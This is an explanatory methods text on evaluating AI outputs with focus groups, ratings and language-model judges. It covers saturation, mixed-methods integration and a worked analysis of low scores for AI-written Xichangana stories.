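Superficial questioning also leads to saturation sooner. In *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018) studied 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic, such as fruits or the things mothers do. New ideas ran out faster when each person said less. Ten people produced 95% of the most important items when they gave full lists, but only 53% when they gave three answers each. A moderator who rushes through the questions may hear nothing new after two groups and conclude that no more groups are needed. In North Carolina,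 the moderator asked every group the same planned questions, which probably helped themes repeat early.

A topic can also come up before researchers fully understand it. Hennink and colleagues traced selected codes through all ten groups to find meaning saturation, the point at which participants stopped adding anything new about a code. "Food taste" reached saturation after two groups, because people kept repeating that healthy food wasn't tasty. "Work success" gained new aspects up to the sixth group, and "cultural expectations" never reached saturation. Most codes needed at least five groups.

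The fifth group mattered because it was the first with young women. They said they needed someone to go with them to exercise classes, and that exercising at home didn't work. A team that stopped after four groups would have found 94% of the codes but missed this. Hennink and colleagues recommend two groups for each kind of participant and found little benefit in a third. STELA's two groups per community meet that standard, but they are too few to compare communities statistically.

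Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024) reviewed the evidence in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* and suggest at least four groups to identify themes and at least eight to understand them. The figure of eight is based on very little research, so researchers can use it as a starting point for a budget, but running eight groups doesn't show that a study is complete.

### The objection to saturation, and information power

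Braun and Clarke think that these studies address the wrong question. To claim saturation, a researcher has to assume that the themes are already in the transcripts and that it is possible to tell when none are left. If researchers create themes by interpreting the transcripts, a new reading can always produce another. Braun and Clarke also point out that codes such as "food taste" are close to summaries of a topic. When the topics come from the researchers' own questions, every group will discuss them and saturation is almost guaranteed. They suspect that many researchers choose a sample size for practical reasons and claim saturation afterwards.

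Wutich and colleagues accept that people misuse the guidelines, but they blame gaps in the evidence and want more studies of the same kind. In AI evaluation, whether a team can say it has run enough groups depends on the kind of finding. If groups are listing faults in a chatbot's answers, they can reach a point where no new faults turn up, at least for one set of answers and one kind of participant, and a team can usefully report that the last two groups added nothing. More groups could always add to an account of what respectful representation means to Pakistanis.

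Braun and Clarke consider information power a better guide. The idea comes from *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies* (Malterud, Siersma and Guassora, 2016) and is that the more relevant information the participants hold, the fewer of them a study needs. Fewer are needed when the question is narrow, the participants have very specific experience, there is an established theory to build on and the conversation is good. The type of analysis also matters, since a close study of a few people needs fewer participants than a comparison across many.

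One long discussion among people who cook by a religion's food rules might be enough to test a chatbot's recipes against those rules. Qadri and colleagues had a much broader question and three countries to cover, so they needed more people, even though the participants knew the subject well and had hours to talk. To use information power, a team has to say what its sample is for, but the concept doesn't produce a number, and two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a study has enough.

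### Answers written by chatbots

All of this assumes that the participants wrote or said the answers themselves. Stafford, Preston and Pike (2024), in *Participant Use of Artificial Intelligence in Online Focus Groups*, ran online groups around 2022 and 2023 in which participants insisted on typing in the chat box. Of the 42 people who typed an answer, nine may have used a language model, but the researchers had no reliable way to identify such answers. Models have improved a lot since then, so nine in 42 should not be taken as a current rate, and researchers should not expect to spot these answers by their style.

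In an AI evaluation, such answers could mean that one chatbot is judging another while the researchers believe they are hearing from a community. If several participants ask similar models the same question, researchers could also think they have reached saturation too early. Meeting in person and asking people to speak both make cheating harder. A moderator can also ask for details, such as when the participant last saw someone celebrate the festival in the picture. It is easier to use a chatbot for written comments made at home before a workshop, like those in the South Asian study, but researchers can ask about them at the workshop.

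### Transcripts coded by language models

Researchers increasingly use language models to code transcripts. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on 60 interviews with mathematics teachers. The model scored each interview on four themes, from 0 (no evidence) to 2 (clear evidence). The researchers compared its scores with those that two human experts had agreed on.

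| How the researchers used the model | Raw agreement | Kappa | Interviews with all four scores right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version of the prompt | 69% | 0.43 | 28% |
| Refined prompt | 76% | 0.49 | 33% |
| Refined prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 0.60 | 47% |
| The same, with a majority vote over ten runs | 81% | 0.61 | 45% |

Refining the instructions improved the results. Adding step-by-step reasoning helped with the refined prompt but made the results worse with the first version. Raw agreement was again misleading. On one theme, the refined prompt without step-by-step reasoning matched the experts 93% of the time, but kappa was only 0.20.

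The pilot test also overestimated performance. Tang and colleagues had tried their prompts on five other interviews and required a kappa above 0.61 before continuing. The prompt they chose passed, but its kappa on the 60 interviews was 0.49. A team that checks a model against a few transcripts could easily overestimate its performance in the same way.

Human coders also disagree, so a fair test compares the model's agreement with them to their agreement with each other. In *Credibility Matters* (2026), an interview study of cryptocurrency influencers, two people coded 120 passages and reached 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Their agreement with the coding done with a language model's help was lower, at 0.55 for one coder and 0.59 for the other.

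A model that agrees with itself may still be wrong. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) reports consistency of 0.92 to 0.95 when one model analysed the same material repeatedly, but leaves the comparison with human coders to future work. Different models shared only 60 to 70% of their themes. Disagreement can be more informative. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026), Kim and Mitchell had pairs of AI coders debate the passages they had coded differently. Coding was more accurate with shorter codebooks and, surprisingly, when the debates were intense and stayed unresolved. The models acknowledged each other's views and proposed alternatives, but unlike human coders they rarely asked clarifying questions.

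Remarks that imply more than their literal meaning are particularly difficult to code. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five models interpret passages from teacher interviews and had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, grade the results. One speaker had said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot". Human raters gave 4.9 out of 5 to the interpretation that the speaker was astonished, but the grading model gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker had not explicitly said so. The model gave 5 to another interpretation that stayed close to the speaker's words, which the human raters scored at 2.2. The model was using a general-purpose definition of faithfulness, so better instructions might have helped. But a coder that interpreted a discussion this literally would record that a participant mentioned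 beards and miss why it bothered them.

The models in these tests are one or two generations old, and current ones probably do better. A team can test this on its own data by having people code a random sample of passages without seeing the model's codes. With only eight discussions to analyse, people can read everything, and the model may be most useful for finding passages they overlooked.

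## How ratings and discussion are combined in one study

Once a team has averaged its ratings and coded its transcripts, it still has to work out what the two sets of findings mean together. A study that collects numerical and qualitative data and draws joint conclusions from them has a mixed-methods design. *Practical Guide to Achieve Rigor and Data Integration in Mixed Methods Research* describes three basic designs:

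- **Convergent:** researchers collect ratings and discussion over the same period and then compare the results, as in the study of AI-made stories in five African communities.
- **Explanatory sequential:** they analyse the ratings first, then hold discussions to find out why people gave them.
- **Exploratory sequential:** they hold discussions first and use them to build a rating form or another instrument.

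In the sequential designs, researchers can use the earlier results to choose who takes part in the next stage or what to ask in it. Peters and Fàbregues (2023), in *Missed opportunities in mixed methods EdTech research?*, call the first "connecting" and the second "building".

A convergent study is quicker, but the researchers compare the results after the participants have gone home, so they can't ask them about anything surprising. A sequential study takes longer, and the developer may update the AI system in the meantime. The team should therefore save the outputs from the first stage and discuss those.

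### Four rating formats and an interview

Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, compared several ways of collecting judgements at the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS. Their study is close to a convergent design. The interviews came straight after the ratings, before anyone had analysed the results, so the results could not shape the interview questions.

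Four language models, chosen in March 2024, answered a question about a page from the institute's intranet. The researchers kept one good and one bad answer from each model. Twenty people judged these eight texts for honesty and comprehensibility, with five people using each rating format. The table shows the average time each format took and Popp and colleagues' estimate of the participant payments needed to compare the four models reliably.

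| What participants did | Average time | People needed | Estimated payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated each text on a five-point scale | 26 minutes | 32 | €169 |
| Picked the best and worst of four texts | 38 minutes | 285 | €2,179 |
| Said whether each text met a criterion | 33 minutes | 382 | €2,492 |
| Chose between two texts at a time | 61 minutes | 299 | €3,673 |

The rating scale looks efficient, but the estimates of how many people each format needs are projected from five participants per format and could be far off. The difference in time is more credible, because comparing every pair of eight texts takes 28 comparisons.

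GPT-4 ranked first and Mistral 7B ranked last in all four formats, but the order of Llama 2 and Luminous Base varied. Different people used each format, so this variation could be due to the people rather than the format. Popp and colleagues say that five people per format are too few to compare the models.

The researchers treat all four formats as valid because texts that software scored as more similar to a reference answer tended to get better ratings. But they had chosen each model's bad text for its low similarity score, so any rater who could recognise a bad answer would have helped produce that result.

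The interviews, however, showed that nine of the 20 participants had trouble deciding whether a text was honest, partly because they thought honesty depended on the author's intent. Others could not tell readability from fluency, or did not know whether to compare a text with the intranet page or with the question. A better rating format would not fix these problems. Three of the five people who compared pairs found the task tedious, and some participants skimmed the texts.

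Every page of the survey also had an open-text field. Participants used it irregularly, often only after a supervisor suggested writing down what they had just said aloud. Most of the written comments were about the quality of particular texts. A comment box may therefore make it easy to collect faults in single outputs, but it may be a poor way to discover that people don't understand the question.

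### Ratings first: the role-play study

Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, collected ratings and then held a discussion. They used training software in which people practise negotiating with a virtual character. The company behind the software had scripted the character's lines. Lu and colleagues had a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, a small model from 2024, write an alternative to the scripted line for each of 23 turns.

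The 38 raters each saw about half of the dialogue. At every turn they chose which of the two lines fitted better, then rated both on six qualities. Most raters preferred the model's line at only three of the 23 turns. On the 1-to-5 rating of overall quality, the model's lines declined relative to the scripted ones by 0.029 points per turn, or about 0.6 points over the whole dialogue (p = 0.001).

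The p-value makes this decline look more certain than it is, because the analysis allowed for differences between raters but not between individual lines. A few weak lines late in the dialogue could produce the same trend. The raters' choices between the two lines showed no significant trend (p = 0.50).

The discussion group was two instructional designers from the company. Lu and colleagues showed them five exchanges, asked what they valued, and looked for qualities that the rating form had missed. The designers wanted lines that flowed naturally and fitted the story, a suitable tone, short sentences, and gentle nudges towards what the learner was supposed to practise.

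Two people can be enough to find a gap in a rating form. This form had no questions about tone, length or nudging, and a team could sensibly add them without knowing how many other designers would agree. But the two designers cannot explain why 38 other people rated later lines differently from earlier ones. The designers were judging the lines as teaching material, saw too few exchanges to notice a trend, and worked for the company whose script was competing with the model. The study therefore follows the order of an explanatory design, with ratings first and discussion second, but the discussion explains little about the ratings.

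The raters themselves could have explained more. Only 5% of them preferred the model's line at turn 12, while 68% did at turn 19. Half the raters came from the researchers' own social networks, so it should have been easy to show some of them those two turns again and ask why they chose as they did.

### Whom to invite back

Researchers can use the ratings to choose people for the follow-up. *Three techniques for integrating data in mixed methods studies* (O'Cathain, 2010) describes a study of a new heart-treatment service that began with 16 interviews. The researchers used these to write a questionnaire for 595 patients and 418 carers, then interviewed 17 patients who were dissatisfied with their aftercare. Interviewing dissatisfied patients is a good way to learn what went wrong with aftercare, but it would give a misleading impression of most patients' experience.

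Researchers need a wider mix of participants to explain a difference between groups. To find out why the religious minority in the earlier example gave the chatbot only 3 out of 7, they should start with typical members, whose scores are close to the middle of their own group. If a group is split between 2s and 5s, nobody is typical, so the researchers should invite people who gave each score.

People who give extreme ratings often have the clearest reasons for them, but some will have misread the scale and others will have been in an unusually bad mood that day. The interviewer can begin by showing people their ratings and asking whether they still agree with them.

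People whose ratings don't fit their group's pattern are the most useful for testing an explanation of it. If the researchers suspect that forbidden meals lowered the minority's scores, they should look for a minority member who gave the chatbot a 6. Perhaps this person never saw a forbidden meal, or doesn't keep the food rules. If the person saw the meals, keeps the rules and didn't mind, the explanation needs revising. The researchers can also learn from someone outside the minority who gave the chatbot a 2, since the same fault may have annoyed other people for another reason. Interviewing these people alone may be best, because they could go along with the majority in a group.

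Combining ratings with discussion requires planning, because researchers can't invite anyone back from an anonymous survey. *Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research* (Moffatt, White and colleagues, 2006) describes a trial in which 96 of the 126 participants agreed to further contact. People who agree may be happier with the AI system than those who refuse, so researchers should compare the two groups' scores.

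### Discussion first: from workshops to rubrics

*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* followed the exploratory order. Between December 2024 and April 2025, the researchers held hour-long online workshops with 10 blind or partially sighted people in the UK, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. Each community discussed two objects, which for the UK participants were the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille.

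Participants looked at 10 to 16 pictures of each object, some generated and some real, or heard them described. They said whether each picture could represent the object to the public and then listed what mattered most in a good picture. The researchers turned these remarks into a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for each object. A guide cane, for example, had to be a long stick with white sections and a tip and could not have a crooked handle or look like a candy cane. A picture passed only if it met every criterion.

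Workshop participants supplied knowledge that a language model lacked. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write a rubric for the braille notetaker, the rubric required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Participants also expressed preferences that could not be looked up. For example, notetakers come with either ordinary or braille keyboards, and the blind participants wanted pictures to show the braille kind.

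The researchers left out criteria that participants disagreed on, such as whether a guide cane may have red tape on it. This makes the rubric easier to apply, but a reader who sees only the final scores will not know that anyone disagreed. The researchers acknowledge that dropping contested criteria risks reproducing the dominant view. A team could instead score contested criteria separately and report them without counting them towards a pass.

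In the second stage, a member of the research team applied the rubrics to 300 new pictures from five image generators, 50 of each object. The pass rate was 40% for guide canes, 8% for braille notetakers, and 0% for the Chundan Vallam, a racing boat from Kerala.

GPT-4o then applied the same rubrics and agreed with the human verdict on 78% to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object. Raw agreement is misleading here too, because so few pictures passed that a judge who rejected every one would have done at least as well on five of the six objects. GPT-4o was useful mainly for the guide cane, where it agreed with the human on 84% of the pictures, while rejecting every picture would have matched on only 60%. It could recognise a white cane but was poor at checking the arrangement of braille dots. A newer model may do better.

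The rubric's verdict matched the majority view of participants for over 80% of the workshop pictures. This is weak support, as the researchers acknowledge, because they had built the rubrics from the same judgements. They also applied the rubrics to new pictures without asking new people, so the study can't show how many other people in Kerala would accept the criteria. To find out, the team could send the rubric, including the contested criteria, to a larger sample of residents and ask them to rate how important each criterion is.

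### A joint display

A joint display is a table or figure that sets numerical results beside qualitative findings on the same question. In this invented example, twelve members of a religious minority and twelve other people privately rated a chatbot's meal plans from 1 to 7 on three questions. Each group then held two discussions.

| Question | Minority average | Others' average | Discussion | Outcome |
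|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the recipes easy to follow? | 5.8 | 5.9 | Both groups found the steps clear | Agreement |
| Do the meals suit your household? | 3.1 | 5.4 | Minority members found forbidden ingredients, and everyday dishes suggested for a feast day | Expansion |
| Is the chatbot respectful? | 5.7 | 5.4 | Minority members in both discussions disliked how it kept calling their food rules "strict" | Contradiction |
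| (No question) | – | – | Several minority members did not want to tell a company their religion | Silence |

The ratings and the discussion agree about the recipes, so the developer can probably leave the instructions as they are. On suitability, the discussion agrees with the ratings and adds detail. A developer who saw only the average ratings might have guessed that forbidden ingredients were a problem, but probably wouldn't have thought of the feast day.

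Silence means that a finding appears in one kind of data but not the other. In the example, the rating form had no question about privacy, so the team could add one next time. Silence can also occur when two groups' ratings differ but nobody mentions the subject in discussion. The moderator may have run out of time, or people may have found the subject embarrassing. O'Cathain notes that researchers should expect some silences, because the methods are good at different things, and that the surprising ones may deserve further investigation.

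A joint display also helps with planning and analysis. A team can draw up the empty table before collecting data to see which questions only one method covers. *Applying mixed methods to pilot feasibility studies to inform intervention trials* warns against using the display only to check for agreement.

When the same people rate and discuss, researchers can also make a table with one row per person, listing each person's scores beside their comments. O'Cathain and colleagues made a similar table with one row for each of 21 research projects. Their interviewees had said that a project needs experienced qualitative researchers to get its qualitative findings published. Two projects in the table showed that such experience was neither necessary nor sufficient, so the team looked for other factors. For a study of a few dozen people, such a table takes perhaps a day to make.

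### When the ratings and the discussion contradict each other

In the example, the minority gave the chatbot 5.7 for respect and then complained that it was condescending. People may have been too polite on the form, or a few loud members may have dominated the discussion. A team that accepts either explanation without checking is choosing the result it prefers.

The team should first check how strong each result is. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% margin for the difference between the groups is about 1.3 points. The minority's average was only 0.3 points higher, so in the wider population the minority could still find the chatbot about a full point less respectful than others do. Even so, 5.7 is a high score from people who had a complaint.

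The team can then work out what each explanation predicts. If a few loud members were responsible, the table of individuals should show the complaint coming from the same two or three people. If one person's remark made the others notice the problem, private ratings should fall after the discussion. If people were rating the chatbot's general manner and complaining about one word, answers without that word should score higher in a new test.

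Moffatt and colleagues examined a contradiction of this kind in their pilot trial, which tested whether advice on claiming welfare benefits improved the health and wellbeing of people over 60 in Newcastle. The questionnaires showed almost no effect. But in interviews with 25 participants, those who had received extra money said it had made a considerable difference and brought them peace of mind.

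The researchers looked for weaknesses in both the trial and the interviews. The trial was too small to detect modest effects, and many people had received their money only recently. The interviewees were slightly older than the other participants and more often had a long-term illness, but their health scores at the start were similar. When the researchers collected more data after two years, both results remained the same. They also found that the questionnaires had not measured some of the benefits people described, such as being able to pay for help at home. The two results did not conflict on physical health, because the interviewees had not expected money to cure them.

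Moffatt and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires had largely measured the wrong outcomes. This is plausible, but it is also the explanation most favorable to the advice service. Everyone interviewed viewed the service positively, including people who had gained nothing from it, so some of the praise may have been gratitude or politeness. Readers can consider that possibility because the paper reports both results.

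Sometimes researchers can test a new explanation on data they already have. O'Cathain describes a study of why people see a doctor that used 22 interviews and a survey of 911 people. The interviews suggested that people who disapprove of wasting doctors' time would be slower to seek help, but the survey did not support this. The researchers reread the interviews and realised that the interviewees were criticising other patients, not themselves, and thought anxiety was a good reason to see a doctor. They then found in the survey that anxiety about symptoms did predict seeking help. A new sample would have been a stricter test, because the researchers had already seen some of the survey results.

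Ratings can also contradict other evidence about the discussion itself, so a satisfaction form alone can miss problems. In *‘It just wasn't going to be heard’*, a study of meetings about diabetes research, the questionnaires suggested that people felt comfortable expressing their opinions in all three meetings. Interviews and observation suggested otherwise for the meeting that brought patients and health professionals together.

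If a contradiction remains after all the checks, the team should report it as unresolved. Krumsvik and Johansen (2026) argue in *Beyond integration* that such a discrepancy can itself be informative, for example when a treatment helps patients on average but some get no benefit. A developer may not need to wait for an answer, because removing the word "strict" from the chatbot's replies has almost no downside, whichever result is closer to the truth.

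### Reported side by side and never joined

Many studies collect both ratings and discussion but never combine them. Their articles report average ratings in one section and quotations in another, and none of the conclusions depends on both. Readers have to notice any contradictions themselves.

In health and disability research, studies often collect both quantitative and qualitative data without analysing them together or reporting what they learned from combining them. *Palliative and End-of-Life Care* found that, of 159 mixed-methods studies in palliative care from 2014 to 2019, two-thirds showed some evidence of combining the methods, but only 26% described what they had learned by doing so. *A comprehensive mapping review of participatory autism research over a 22-year period* found 83 studies that had collected both kinds of data, 58 of which had not analysed them together. These shares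 could be quite different in AI evaluation.

Poor planning is probably one cause. Krumsvik and Johansen cite a review of 57 mixed-methods studies in educational psychology, 35% of which gave no identifiable reason for mixing methods. Combining the results also takes time after both analyses are finished, when the budget may have run out. O'Cathain recommends scheduling this time and deciding in advance who will do the work, which matters most when different people handle the numbers and the transcripts.

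The role-play study only partly combined its ratings with its discussion. Lu and colleagues point out that the designers raised qualities missing from the rating form, but the form also included a quality missing from the designers' main themes. Of all the qualities rated, how interesting a line was correlated most strongly with its overall rating, at 0.66, yet interest was not among the five themes from the designers' discussion. Perhaps the raters wanted to be entertained, while the designers cared more about what a learner would practise. If so, a company that chose its model by overall rating could end up with a character that is more amusing but teaches less.

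## Using discussion to explain why groups scored differently

The two designers in the role-play study could say little about why other people had rated the lines as they did. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, the August 2026 study of AI-made stories in five African communities, the people who discussed the stories had also scored them. One community gave far lower scores than the other four, and the discussions offer some clues about why.

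The 19 participants came from the Hausa of northern Nigeria, the Kikuyu and Luo of Kenya, the AmaXhosa of South Africa and the Xichangana community around Maputo in Mozambique. Seven language models from 2024 and 2025 wrote 199 first-person stories about everyday life with diabetes, roughly 40 for each community. Each story had four paragraphs, and an image generator illustrated every paragraph. The Xichangana stories were in Portuguese and the others in English, because those are the languages of formal writing in the respective countries.

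Participants first practised on 20 stories and spent an hour discussing where they agreed and disagreed. Each person then scored the stories only for their own community, from 0 (no recognisable cultural content) to 100 (strong cultural alignment). They also marked the passages and parts of pictures that influenced them, and noted whether each fitted their community.

| Community | Raters | Average score | Agreement among raters (ICC) |
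|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 3 | 57.4 | 0.81 |
| AmaXhosa | 2 | 62.8 | 0.63 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 76.2 | 0.60 |
| Luo | 6 | 65.6 | 0.63 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 24.5 | 0.33 |

After the scoring, each community held three discussions, 15 in all, of about two hours each. The first covered stories on which the raters had broadly agreed, which gave them a shared vocabulary for what made a story fit or fail. The second covered stories on which they had differed, to bring out unstated expectations. In the third, they reviewed the whole set and picked the strongest and weakest stories.

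Starting with agreement is sensible because once people have settled what they mean by "generic", they can tell whether they disagree about a story or only about the word. The drawback is that ideas from the first session may shape what people say in the next two. Because each community met separately and read only its own stories, the Xichangana participants could explain what they disliked, but the researchers had to work out for themselves why the Xichangana scores were lower than the Luo scores.

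### Why the agreement figure is so low

An ICC of 0.33 might seem a good reason to distrust the Xichangana scores. Most of the shortfall probably comes from how similar the scores were. For agreement among raters, the ICC is

ICC = variance between stories ÷ (variance between stories + variance from rater disagreement)

The Xichangana scores had a standard deviation (SD) of only 4.5 points. If that figure describes the stories' average scores, the underlying differences between stories had an SD of about 3.5 points, and individual raters differed from the shared view by about 5 points. In the table, rater disagreement stays at 5 points while the stories vary more.

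| SD between stories | SD of rater disagreement | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.80 |

Raters who differ by about 5 points on a 100-point scale agree rather well. The same four raters could have matched the Hausa figure if the stories had been more varied. The researchers give a similar explanation for the low ICC, saying that the Xichangana raters all found the stories inadequate and differed only on finer distinctions.

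The form of the ICC also matters. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, list ten forms and ask researchers to state which one they used. The ICC of 0.33 is for a single rater's score, and it counts a rater who always scores 5 points higher than the others as disagreeing with them. The ICC for the average of all four raters is 0.66. A developer should therefore not use one person's scores to rank the 40 Xichangana stories. But the low ICC casts little doubt on the average score of 24.5, which is 33 points below the next community's.

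### What the participants objected to

The researchers pooled examples from all 15 discussions and sorted them into eight ways in which a story can misrepresent a community.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Details come from another community | Sadza, a Zimbabwean food, appeared in Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa stories |
| Hallucination | The model invents or misdescribes a custom | A story presented umxhentso, an AmaXhosa dance, as a food |
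| Forced insertion | A correct detail has no connection with the rest | A lone Kikuyu name felt "thrown in" |
| Norm violation | Somebody behaves improperly | A character wore a hat in a hospital, which is disrespectful in Mozambique |
| Register conflation | The language is the wrong variety or tone | Xichangana stories used Brazilian grammar |
| Cross-modal inconsistency | Text and picture conflict | The two showed different settings or identities |
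| Stereotyping | The same narrow images recur | Pictures reduced a community to a few tropes |
| Omission | Expected details are missing | An AmaXhosa participant said "anybody from any culture" could tell the story |

The most obvious clue to the low Xichangana scores is the objection to Brazilian grammar. One participant complained that the stories kept using the gerund, which is "very characteristic of Brazilians". Brazilians normally say "estou comendo" for "I am eating", while the usual form in European Portuguese, the official standard in Mozambique, is "estou a comer". An English reader might react similarly to American speech in a story set in Yorkshire.

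However, the participant was describing the text and did not say how much the grammar lowered any score. Xichangana participants had other complaints, including the hat and a story in which one of them "did not find markers" of the culture. The researchers don't report how often each mechanism came up in each community, so their list shows what can go wrong but not which mechanism produced the gap.

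### Other explanations for the gap

At least five explanations are plausible, and each makes a different prediction.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The Portuguese was Brazilian | Participants object to the text more than other communities do, and scores rise when a Mozambican corrects the language |
| The models knew little about Xichangana life | The text contains few fitting details, and scores stay low after the correction |
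| The pictures were worse | Participants object to the pictures more than other communities do, and the text alone scores normally |
| The raters were stricter | They give low scores even to stories by Mozambican authors |
| The four raters were unusual | Four other people from the community give higher scores |

The passages and picture regions that participants marked while scoring can help test the first three. These figures are calculated from the study's published counts.

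| Community | Marked text that did not fit | Marked picture regions that did not fit | Fitting passages marked per rater and story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 15% | 34% | 14.0 |
| AmaXhosa | 21% | 43% | 9.8 |
| Kikuyu | 4% | 15% | 13.3 |
| Luo | 11% | 13% | 10.2 |
| Xichangana | 28% | 33% | 6.8 |

The pictures are unlikely to be the main cause of the Xichangana raters' lower scores. These raters objected to about the same share of picture regions as the Hausa raters and a smaller share than the AmaXhosa raters, but both communities gave scores more than 30 points higher.

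The text drew the largest share of objections and had the fewest fitting passages. Either Brazilian Portuguese or a lack of local knowledge would produce this pattern. But participants chose what to mark, and someone bored by a story may mark less of it.

The marks are also consistent with the Xichangana raters being stricter than other groups. They judged 72% of the text they marked to be fitting, but gave the stories 24.5 out of 100. On the study's scale, a score from 21 to 40 means that some cultural markers are present but weakly integrated or generic. Another rater could find the same passages just as fitting and still give a score in the fifties.

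The small number of raters doesn't explain the gap by itself, because the Hausa group had three and the AmaXhosa group only two. The four raters could still be unusual, since the researchers found participants through collaborators and community networks. Their close agreement doesn't rule this out, because they discussed the practice stories before scoring the real ones, and one exacting person could have lowered everyone's scores.

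Several of these explanations could be true together. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) distinguishes rival explanations that exclude each other from "coincident" ones, which contribute to an outcome independently. Brazilian grammar might account for 20 of the missing points and strict raters for the rest, so evidence for one explanation is not necessarily evidence against another. The scores alone cannot separate the explanations, because only the Xichangana stories were in Portuguese. The researchers warn against treating the gap as a direct measure of how hard it is to write for each community.

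### What the automated judges can add

A judge that applied the same standard to all five communities might show whether the Xichangana raters were strict. The researchers had five newer language models score every story, including its pictures, on the same scale as the participants. Each model scored each story three times, and the researchers averaged the results.

For Xichangana, the models' scores were 35 to 45 points higher than the participants', a difference the researchers call bias. Adding the reported bias to the participants' averages gives the models' approximate averages, shown here for two models.

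| Community | Participants | GPT-5.5 | Kimi-K2.6 | Correlation of Kimi-K2.6 with participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 57.4 | 60 | 58 | 0.74 |
| AmaXhosa | 62.8 | 63 | 62 | 0.33 |
| Kikuyu | 76.2 | 61 | 60 | 0.54 |
| Luo | 65.6 | 62 | 60 | 0.89 |
| Xichangana | 24.5 | 61 | 63 | 0.49 |

Both models gave every community's stories an average score of about 60. The models may have missed faults that were obvious to a Mozambican. They had general instructions and no examples from any community, so they might not have treated Brazilian grammar as a fault. Or the stories may have been about equally good in every community, and the Xichangana raters may have been strict. Both explanations fit the models' scores, so the scores are little help in choosing between the explanations.

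The Kikuyu scores are just as ambiguous. The two models scored those stories about 15 points lower than the participants did, so the models may have been harsh or the four Kikuyu raters may have been generous. A team that wants to learn what a community thinks can reasonably treat the community's scores as correct and call any departure a bias, but it can't then cite that bias as evidence that the raters were not strict.

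An automated judge with the wrong average can still be useful if it ranks the stories correctly. The correlation between its scores and the participants' scores measures this, where 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship. All five models had correlations of 0.82 or more for the Luo stories, but none exceeded 0.40 for the AmaXhosa stories.

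The researchers tested 25 correlations, one for each pairing of five models with five communities, so they required a p-value below 0.002. With 40 stories, a correlation must be at least about 0.47 to meet that threshold. Kimi-K2.6's correlation meets it for Xichangana (0.49) but not for AmaXhosa (0.33). A developer might conclude that the model can help rank Xichangana stories but not AmaXhosa ones.

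That conclusion would be wrong, because nobody has shown that the two correlations differ. Their 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.21 to 0.70 and 0.02 to 0.58, which overlap a good deal. To compare them directly, a statistician first applies Fisher's transformation, which makes the standard error nearly the same for all correlations:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

Fisher's z-transformation turns the correlations of 0.49 and 0.33 into 0.54 and 0.34, a difference of about 0.19. Each transformed correlation from 40 stories has a variance of about 1/(40 − 3), so the standard error of the difference is √(1/37 + 1/37), or 0.23. If the true correlations were equal, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. Another model, Qwen-3.5-9B, did slightly better on AmaXhosa (0.40) than on Xichangana (0.39).

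*The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006) is about this mistake, which can occur even when the p-values are far apart. *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p-values of 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, and 0.005, which most would find convincing. The estimates behind them are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they came from two identical experiments, the difference between them would be only about 1.1 times its own standard error, which chance could easily produce.

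Chance is a poor explanation for the contrast between Luo and AmaXhosa, because the correlations of 0.89 and 0.33 for Kimi-K2.6 are more than four standard errors apart after the transformation. But the model may not account for all of that gap. The AmaXhosa averages come from only two people, and noisy human scores reduce the correlation that any judge can reach. The narrow spread of the Xichangana scores has a similar effect. The researchers recommend checking automated judges against people from each community before relying on them, which seems right whatever the cause of the gap.

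### Weighing the evidence

Political scientists often have to explain a single event that they can't repeat as an experiment, such as a decision not to use nuclear weapons. They use process tracing, which means looking within one case for evidence that helps distinguish between explanations. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four kinds of test, which differ in how much passing supports an explanation and how much failing weakens it.

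| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | Example from the Xichangana stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | It gains a little | It loses a little | If the language was the cause, somebody will probably complain about it |
| Hoop | It survives | It is eliminated | If the pictures were the cause, raters must have objected to them unusually often |
| Smoking gun | It is confirmed | It loses a little | If the language was the cause, a story that happened to use Mozambican Portuguese might score far above the rest |
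| Doubly decisive | It is confirmed and its rivals are eliminated | It is eliminated | A new experiment that changes only the language |

The explanation based on pictures failed its hoop test, but that doesn't quite eliminate it. The Xichangana raters may have found an ordinary number of faults in the pictures but minded them more. Collier warns against applying the four categories rigidly, because the strength of a test depends on what else the researcher assumes. Doubly decisive evidence is rare in practice, according to BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods.

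In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends later work that replaces these categories with probabilities. It uses Bayes' rule, which for two competing explanations is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the first is true ÷ probability if the second is true)

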